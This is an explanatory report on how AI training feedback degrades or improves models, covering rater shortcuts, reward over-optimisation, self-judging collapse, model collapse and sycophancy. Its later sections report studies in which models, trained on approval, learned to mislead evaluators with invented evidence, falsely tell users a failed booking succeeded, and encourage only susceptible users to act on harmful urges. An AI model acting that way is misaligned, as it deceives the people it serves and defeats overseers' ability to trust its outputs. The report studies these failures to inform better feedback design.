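Companies also pay contractors to rate chatbot answers, and some contractors let a chatbot do the rating. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* summarises an investigation published by 404 Media in September 2026. Internal documents prohibit contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers from using AI, but workers said colleagues do it all the time and lose their jobs for it. Some of these rating projects have more than 10,000 contractors. The evidence comes from internal documents and a few anonymous workers, so it doesn't show what share of the ratings came from AI.

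Contractors who use chatbots to rate answers are difficult to catch. The guidelines tell auditors not to use detection software, because it is unreliable, and to look instead for signs such as repetitive phrasing and suspiciously fast work. But when a contractor asks a chatbot which answer is better and then just clicks on it, auditors have no phrasing to examine.

Another contractor, who had worked for several companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. That sounds more harmful than asking a chatbot, but it may do less damage. Suppose 55% of honest evaluators prefer an accurate answer to a more flattering one, and consider what happens if a fifth of all evaluators stop rating honestly:

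- If they choose at random, the accurate answer gets 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 50% = 54% of the votes.
- If they pick whichever answer they think is worse, it gets 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53%.
- If they all ask a chatbot that prefers the flattering answer, it gets 0.8 × 55% = 44% and loses.

Random choices partly cancel out, and even evaluators who try to pick the worse answer disagree about which one that is. But when a chatbot wrongly prefers a flattering answer, the evaluators who rely on it all make the same mistake, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to prefer flattery. The chatbot's ratings do no harm when it is right, but companies pay for human ratings largely to find the cases in which it is wrong.

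This kind of feedback deprivation is especially hard to see because the same number of ratings still arrive on time. It could also affect audits. If the contractor who checks closed help-desk tickets pasted each one into a chatbot built on the same model as the router, she would approve most of the router's mistakes. The company would still be paying for 100 human checks a week, and the router's measured accuracy would go up.

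## When a model's own judgment replaces human feedback

Contractors who let a chatbot do their rating are breaking the rules, but many developers deliberately replace human ratings with a model's judgments because people are slow and expensive. A "judge" here is whatever decides if an output was good enough to learn from, whether a person, a measured outcome or a model. A model can judge millions of outputs a day, so the amount of feedback may even rise. But when it approves a bad output, training makes similar outputs more likely. Errors can then lead to more errors even if no users leave and no reviewers lose skill. This loop is easier to test than the others because researchers can run all of it on a computer.

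### Why a fixed reward model becomes less reliable

A reward model usually learns people's preferences from their comparisons of answers that an early version of the chatbot wrote. As training changes the chatbot, its answers look less like the ones people compared, so the reward model's scores become less reliable even though the reward model hasn't changed.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as its example. If the longer answer was always the better one in the comparisons, the reward model will give longer answers higher scores. The chatbot's answers then grow past the point where extra length helps, while their scores keep rising.

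To measure the effect without paying for many human ratings, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between answers, then trained a language model to score well on one of them. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. This pattern is called reward over-optimisation.

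They measured the amount of training by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original's. With reinforcement learning, true quality followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where the original model scores zero and α and β are constants for a given reward model. Larger reward models have a smaller β. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance all of the gain has gone, and beyond it the formula puts the chatbot below its starting point.

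Much the same happened when they left the language model unchanged, had it write n answers to each request, and kept the one with the highest score. The curve for this method is d(α − βd), which returns to zero at twice the distance of the peak. They chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it also fit new results for n up to 60,000. More comparisons improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000, the small reward models did little better than chance.

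How much training can a given stock of comparisons support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in quality is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training can't raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm also makes extra comparisons lose value quickly. Doubling the gain requires raising M to roughly the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. The same pattern fitted the paper's experiments well, with up to 300,000 comparisons. But the proof assumes that the developer picks the pairs without any information about their quality, so someone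 who keeps asking new questions based on earlier replies might exceed the limit.

### Refreshing the preferences

One response is to make better use of old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to comparisons whose answers resemble what the chatbot now writes, and retrains the reward model in stages. It also argues that even unlimited comparisons of the original chatbot's answers may not lead to the best possible model.

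The more direct response is to ask people again. If a developer splits the training into k rounds and starts each with a new reward model, the formula from Gao and colleagues gives an extra βd ln k in quality. Taken literally, the formula makes the maximum gain k times as large. Gao and colleagues warn that this result can't hold for every k, and it rests on assumptions they had not tested.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of people. With only one round, quality fell sharply after long training. With four, it held up much better, though the improvement mostly flattened after the third and some over-optimisation remained. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, as did restarting the chatbot from its original version every time. Chatbots that had already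 over-optimised often failed to recover with further training, even with new comparisons. A company whose feedback lapses and later returns would therefore benefit from having kept an old copy of its model.

Comparisons between a model's current answers can also be much more informative than comparisons between its old ones. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a 9-billion-parameter model after every 64 choices. For each request, the model wrote 16 answers, and the program selected the pair for which its reward model's prediction was least certain. Another reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, then chose between the two in place of a human rater. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this matched ordinary training on 200,000 choices between the original model's answers, though some of the reduction came from picking informative pairs. The paper's forecast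 of a thousandfold reduction at a million choices is an extrapolation. Still, a company short of raters could plausibly get by with far fewer ratings if they concern its current model.

But new feedback doesn't make up for a faulty training method. Models trained with earlier versions of this method tended to improve and then get much worse, even while new choices were still arriving. Asghari and colleagues prevented this decline by adding a small constant to every training signal.

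### Small models that trained every night

Most studies of self-training cover one or a few rounds. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed small language models for much longer, in 127 simulated runs of up to a year. The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and in most runs the smaller one worked in a simulated online shop:

1. By day, the model tried to find and buy the right product for 30 requests.
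2. A simulated user reacted to each attempt.
3. A judge decided which attempts the model should learn from.
4. At night, the program trained a small set of added weights on the accepted attempts and on recent ones from earlier nights.
5. In the morning, the model took an exam of 50 shopping tasks that were never part of its training, with a score from 0 to 100 for how well its purchases matched the requests.

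The first experiment compared five judges over 14 days, with five runs each, though one of the self-judging runs crashed.

| Judge | Average score on day 14 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 63 | 0.2 |
| User's stated verdict, read without error | 42 | 23 |
| The model itself | 27 | 12 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23 | 17 |
| None (the model never learned) | 14 | 2 |

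The self-judging models learned quickly, averaging 55 on day 7, but a week later their average had fallen to 27. With so few runs, that isn't reliably better than the 14 scored by models that never learned. The runs that relied on users' stated verdicts had at most seven attempts each to learn from, but none of those attempts was a failure. Three of these runs reached at least 54, and the other two barely changed.

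Kongsilp then ran a year-long test of the self-judging models that also received input from the user. The average score across five runs peaked at 52 around day 6, then fell back to its pre-training level of 15 by day 14. After a year it was 5, with three of the runs at zero. A single run judged by the true outcome ended at 61. In separate 14-day runs, Kongsilp tried four designs for the added weights, some of them meant to protect earlier learning, and scores declined with all four.

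### Polite reactions to failure

A second model could read the users' reactions instead. If the second model's weights stay fixed, the model in training can't change how it is judged. Kongsilp built three versions of this second model. The first did fairly well with users whose reactions plainly matched the outcome, so the next test used more realistic users, who were sometimes vague or polite about failures.

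One of these users asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the user replied "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The second reader scored this as a complete success, and the failed attempt went into that night's training. On the first night, three of the five runs trained on one to three conversations in which the user politely gave up. Those three runs scored 0 to 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two ended at 55 and 57.

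The third reader first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. If it isn't, the model learns nothing from it. In a test on recorded reactions, the reader mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. The test was not fully independent, because the instructions for labelling the reader's training data included an example almost identical to the loafers reply. Four of the five runs with this reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. The fifth learned from a single give-up on the first night and stayed at zero.

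The four good runs then fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, while the runs with true outcomes stayed near 62. Failures made up no more than 10% of what the declining models learned from, but these models had only about two accepted attempts a day instead of 20. This shortage is the most obvious explanation for the decline, but the first reader's runs had even fewer accepted attempts, and most of them kept their gains for 14 days. Limiting a true-outcome run to two attempts a day would help settle the question, and Kongsilp names this as a next step. If the shortage is the cause, a company that keeps training its model on a small amount of correct feedback could make it lose what it had already learned.

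In the shop, users always knew whether the purchase was right. The last experiment moved to customer service, where the model changes bookings, orders or phone plans in a database that the customer can't see. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights. The model failed to do so, but the customer believed it had and called the result perfect. The third reader understood such thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. A better reader wouldn't help, because the customer's words contain no information about the database.

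After 30 days of using customers' thanks to identify successes, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. Using true outcomes, it fell to 13%. About three quarters of the successes it learned from were airline conversations, and it got worse at phone support, which it never practised. With three runs each, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance, but on airline tasks alone the rates were 2% with thanks and 35% with true outcomes. The smaller model did no worse with thanks than with true outcomes, apparently because it learned from so few conversations.

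### Worse than not learning

The shopping model that was never updated scored 14 on day 14, about where it had started, since the shop had not changed either. Models that kept training with a poor judge could end far lower, at 5 after a year of self-judging or between 0 and 3 after learning from polite give-ups. An operator who has lost good feedback may therefore do better to stop training than to let the model grade itself.

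The collapse also reinforced itself. A model that rarely completes a purchase produces almost only failures, so anything the judge accepts is probably a failure too. In the three runs that collapsed with the second reader, failures made up at least 96% of the examples the model learned from.

This circularity makes one of Kongsilp's main statistics hard to interpret. Across 97 runs in the shop, runs with a higher share of failures among their accepted attempts tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81), but a collapsed model would produce that pattern whatever had caused the collapse. The first night is better evidence, because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and that run never learned from anything.

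"Collapse" here mostly meant losing the ability to finish a purchase. Before training, the model bought a product in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After training with true outcomes as the judge, it bought one in 99% of tasks, while the collapsed models did so in 4%. The purchases matched the requests about as well as before, so training mostly changed whether the models finished a purchase. Subtler skills might not change in the same way.

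The models are also tiny by current standards, and a larger one may judge its own work better. All the users were simulated, and most comparisons used three to five runs. The training also differed slightly, because in the shop the model got a second try at attempts that a judge rejected, except when the judge was the true outcome. The experiments are good evidence that a self-reinforcing decline can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens in commercial systems.

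### Learning from majority votes

On math problems, a model can supply its own labels by voting. It answers each problem many times, the most common final answer counts as correct, and training rewards the answers that match it.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the majority. On two sets of problems, it peaked at about the same accuracy as a model trained on the true answers. On a third set, of 17,398 problems, it kept pace for the first 400 to 600 training steps and then got much worse, while the other model kept improving. As its accuracy fell, agreement between its answers rose sharply. It had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earned a perfect reward because every answer then matched the majority.

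On any single problem, voting can only strengthen what the model already tends to answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that each idealised update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2, and a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35%, three updates raise the wrong answer to 84% and cut the right one to 9%. They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it initially preferred, whether or not that answer was right.

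The size of the accuracy gain from voting is therefore puzzling. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes it to all the problems updating the same weights. In a typical batch, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems account for the rest. A wrong label does lasting damage only if other wrong labels push the weights the same way. A hundred pushes in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times one push, compared with a hundred times if they all point the same way.

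True labels push training in a strong common direction. Randomly reversing up to 30% of them preserved that direction, but reversing the same share by a single rule for all problems, based on response length, destroyed it. The errors of majority voting had almost no common direction, so they mostly cancelled out, but the model trained on true answers still finished ahead.

If scattered errors cancel out, collapse should begin when the errors become consistent, and other experiments fit this. He and colleagues tried five kinds of self-assigned reward, and all of them rose and then fell. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. But in another test, training on only 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for all 600 steps, while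 training on 512 or more led to collapse. Training on one set of 32 problems improved the model's results on other tests, although nearly all of its majority answers to those problems were wrong.

More data usually makes training safer, so this needs explaining. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, describes a race. With N problems, each one gets only 1/N of the training, so the model settles its answer to any particular problem more slowly as N grows. A habit that affects every answer, such as a leaning towards one number, gets a push from all the problems at once and grows at the same speed whatever N is. With enough problems, the habit wins. The critical number is about

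ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the chance imbalance that starts the habit, λ is how strongly the habit affects each answer, and G is smaller when the model is more confident to begin with. Halving λ would allow roughly four times as many problems. In a small language model, removing the shared habit prevented collapse entirely. But forecasts made from the state of that model before training were often wrong about which runs would collapse, so the theory explains the pattern better than it predicts individual cases.

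The damage may be less severe than the fall in accuracy suggests. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after majority-vote training collapsed in mathematics, models did about as well as before on programming and general tests. Their reasoning stayed mostly orderly, but they ended with a consistent wrong answer. Shafayat and colleagues, however, saw nearly random text before the final answer.

A small set of problems with known answers is enough to show when to stop training, and stopping early keeps most of the gain. Newer methods try to detect a wrong majority answer before it becomes fixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that these safeguards reduce the problem, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

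### Model collapse

Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote, sometimes unintentionally, because so much of it is online. For *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles. They then replaced the articles with text the model wrote, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Later generations produced more and more nonsense. Given a passage about medieval church building, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

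A bell curve shows one reason. If you repeatedly draw 100 numbers from the curve and fit a new curve to them, the variance shrinks by 1% on average each round, because the standard fit measures spread around the sample's own average. After 100 rounds, about 37% of the original variance is left on average. Rare cases disappear first, and no later generation can recover them from the data it has. This loss occurs even when no model judges the outputs, and Ding treats it as a separate failure from the collapse of majority voting.

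The outcome depends heavily on whether developers keep the original data. Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping a random 10% of it made the decline much milder. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding to it. In a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If every generation's data stay in the training set, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed the same pattern. Developers have little reason to throw away human text, so the extreme version of model collapse is unlikely in practice. But they can't use old text to correct a model's errors about anything that changed after people wrote it.

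Training a model on its own outputs isn't harmful in itself. In Kongsilp's year-long run with true outcomes, the model learned only from its own successful attempts, and its score stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 on.

### AI feedback and automatic checks

Some ways of replacing human ratings work very well. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model picks which of two answers follows them better. Those choices then train a reward model. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) reports that Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on AI feedback were about as well aligned as models trained on human feedback. Anthropic's original version still used human ratings to teach the model to be helpful, and used the AI's choices to teach it to be harmless.

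Developers can also reuse someone else's reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a chatbot, uses a freely available reward model and no new human ratings. Its developers had to add a penalty for long answers to work around the reward model's weaknesses, and they found that the model couldn't consistently score answers to one set of complex instructions.

The largest gains have come from automatic checks. Finding a proof may take a mathematician years, but a proof checker such as Lean can verify one in seconds. Running a program against its tests is also quick. He et al. list DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 among the models that improved greatly in mathematics and programming by training on checkable answers. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal mathematics. These checks are as reliable for a strong model's outputs as for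 a weak one's.

A model can check its own solutions if checking is much easier than solving. A study by He and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote solutions and then judged whether they were right. Early in training, its judgments became less accurate as it began to exploit them, but they recovered, and its solutions kept improving. A model that had already been trained to follow instructions rose from about 60% to over 80% correct. A model without that training succeeded with only one of two wordings of the request to check.

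These successes depend more on how many bad outputs the judge would accept, and how easily training can find them, than on keeping the judge fixed. A fixed judge can't explain them, because Gao and colleagues' reward models and Kongsilp's readers were fixed too. A proof checker accepts almost no false proofs, so a model can train against it for a very long time. A reward model accepts many bad answers unlike those it learned from, and long training finds them. AI feedback falls in between. Written principles supply human judgment from outside the model being trained, but the judge can still misapply them, so the limits on over-optimisation apply to AI feedback too.

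An automatic proof checker confirms that a proof fits the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Much everyday work has no automatic check at all. For example, nothing in the text of a help-desk ticket shows that a new team now handles invoices.

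## When human feedback makes a model worse

People still have to judge a model's outputs where no automatic check exists. The argument that losing human feedback degrades a model depends on those judgments correcting errors. If they sometimes add errors instead, losing them could improve the model. The best-known case of feedback making a model worse involves ChatGPT.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

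In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

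An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while signals that reward pleasing the user score it 0.4 points below. If one change makes the pleasing signals 25% of the total, the frank answer still leads by 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.125 points. A second change that adds another 25% would also pass if tested alone. With both changes, the pleasing signals make up 50% of the total, and the flattering answer leads by 0.05 points.

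The new version's results on OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with everyone else's, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

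The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and training had just optimized the model for them, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved. The testers' impression was vague, but it didn't depend on those ratings.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. It monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

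So users' reactions contributed to the fault and also helped expose it. A click rates one answer, but people who complain about flattery have often compared several. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who gave ChatGPT deliberately flawed proposals, tried the same request on Claude or Gemini, or pretended to be a second person to see if the answer changed. Few people will do this, but a company needs only a few such reports to start investigating.

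### How a small preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more often with users who are wrong. Their idealised version of this training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Here r is the answer's reward, and β sets how strongly the training favours answers with higher rewards.

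Suppose that when a user says something false, raters prefer, 60% of the time, an answer that agrees over one that corrects the user. A reward model that matches this preference scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. A model that originally agreed with 20% of false claims would agree with 27% at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10.

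These raters do choose the correction two times out of five, but their bias is systematic, so more ratings wouldn't average it out. The effect also depends on the starting model, because training can't amplify agreement with false claims if the model never agrees with them.

The example gives every agreeing answer the same reward, but real rewards vary. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make a heavily trained model more likely to agree, even if corrections score higher on average. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

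The proposed remedy is a penalty just large enough to stop agreement from rising, applied to answers that agree with the user. In the example, the penalty would be 0.41. Developers would have to apply it only where the user is wrong, or the model would also learn to contradict people who are right.

### Training models to win approval

Raters can also approve a wrong answer because they can't tell that it's wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program.

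The researchers trained the models on stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a trial run had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged work the models had produced before and after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

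| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The readers earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they spent as long on the trained model's answers as on the original's. Even so, in the first case they did worse than chance on the trained model's answers, judging them wrongly 58.5% of the time.

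The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones could pass every test an evaluator thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the training method.

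A model trained on user feedback may also learn whom to mislead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Like Kongsilp's customers who thanked an agent for failures, the users had no way to check whether the booking had worked, and they tended to react badly if the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

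In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges to do things such as take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged only them. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training, presumably because those tests contain few signs that a user is susceptible. A random audit of 300 real conversations would have a better chance of finding the problem, since about six would be with such users.

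Attempts to prevent this only partly worked. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about success but learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. The same kinds of harm appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters. But all the users were simulated, and some of their reactions were deliberately unrealistic, so the experiments don't show how often this happens with real people.

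Evidence from real conversations is similar but less extreme. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs up more often than average.

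Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given in the middle of a chat can't reflect regret that comes later. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably give riskier answers lower scores. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became a larger share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

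Sycophancy also persists in OpenAI's newer models. In tests of ChatGPT's chat interface, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and disagreed with users more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply.

### When people and AI decide together

In many systems, a person sees the model's suggestion and then makes the final decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether this works better than relying on either alone. It pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

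The differences here are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

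One research team's experiments show both patterns. People were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If Meta's models do make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, letting reviewers overrule them could lower accuracy.

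*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that these experiments predate today's language models and mostly used simpler classifiers. Newer results are not much more encouraging. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

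*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that chose between GPT-5-mini's answer and people's answers based on how confident each was. The system answered 69.3% of questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone. The gain was small because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

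Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more room for improvement on 3,957 questions about topics such as deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they made different mistakes, so always picking the right answer when either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy. None of the methods the researchers tried for choosing between the two consistently came close to this.

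Human panels had almost the same overall accuracy when shown three possible answers from Sonnet (61.7%) as without them (62.5%). But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6% with the answers and 36.7% without, so they corrected about 280 of Sonnet's roughly 1,370 errors instead of about 500. The researchers had chosen tasks that models find hard, and they don't treat the comparison as proof of cause and effect. Still, a company that tracked only its reviewers' overall accuracy would hardly notice losing nearly half of their corrections.

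People may do better when they learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the pooled analysis and finds that only 10 included experiments that told participants the right answers. In those experiments, combinations of person and AI did slightly better than whichever was better alone (g = 0.12), while in the rest they did slightly worse (g = −0.17).

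The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its advice, at 0.30 with the right answers and −0.31 without. This fits the earlier chatbot experiment in which people stopped trusting a bad adviser only after learning the correct answers. But none of the 74 papers deliberately compared the same task with and without the right answers, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

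### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

People sometimes report that a model has declined when its behaviour has changed but its abilities haven't. In mid-2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had deteriorated. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared GPT-4's March and June versions and seemed to confirm this. In the original test, the March version correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

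*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always said "prime" and the June version nearly always said "composite". They concluded that neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime, and that only the default guess had changed.

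Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. Always guessing "prime" would now score only 50%, but the March version may have reached 84% just by ruling out composites that end in an even digit or a 5. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in one of these digits. A model that recognised them and called everything else prime would score about 84%. The critics had left out numbers with small factors, which may be why their results seem to conflict with this one.

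Other tasks also suggest a change in behavior. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to count certain numbers step by step, its accuracy dropped from 84% in March to 35% in June. When they asked for just the answer, accuracy rose slightly, from 27% to 32%. The June version had mostly stopped writing out its steps, even when told to.

The share of GPT-4's coding answers that passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and 70% of its answers passed once the researchers removed the marks. GPT-4 had become better at these programming problems, but anyone whose software ran its answers directly would have seen far more failures. Their complaints would have been justified, although training the model to program better would not have fixed the problem.

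OpenAI didn't explain what had caused the changes, so they aren't evidence that user feedback made GPT-4 worse. Researchers also need to know how much a model's answers vary without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues measured this by asking the same version twice, and 2.8% or 7.0% of the answers differed, depending on the version. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed, well above either figure.

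Large shifts in a model's behaviour still happen. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared two tests of ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's API, made about two months apart in 2025. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by roughly ten to one in August, but helpful behaviours were ahead by a similar margin in October.

### When feedback helps

A thumbs-up is evidence of a good answer only if people approve good answers more often than bad ones. If users approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a thumbs-up doubles the odds that an answer is right. If they approve 80% of both, a thumbs-up provides no evidence either way. If they approve 80% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, training on approval makes the model worse, however many ratings it uses. Approval can also become weaker evidence during training, as it did when Wen and colleagues' evaluators began to approve more wrong answers.

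Feedback helps only if the person giving it can see the outcome. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had money at stake and still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones in three minutes. A company can often get better feedback cheaply by asking later. For example, a traveller who rates a booking agent at the end of the chat knows only what the agent told her, but at the airport she will know whether she has a ticket.

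The person giving feedback also needs a reason to report the outcome truthfully. Help-desk teams have a reason to report misrouted tickets, because keeping one means doing someone else's work. A user who enjoys a chatbot's praise has no such reason to give the response a low rating. Williams and colleagues add that some users may deliberately reward harmful behaviour because they want more of it. Negative feedback is often more reliable than positive feedback, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

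Finally, the people who give feedback should be representative of those affected by the system, including people who never use it, such as someone who receives a breakup message that a chatbot wrote. But including everyone isn't enough. The susceptible 2% in the therapy experiment gave feedback, but they rewarded what they wanted to hear before they experienced the consequences, which taught the model to harm them.

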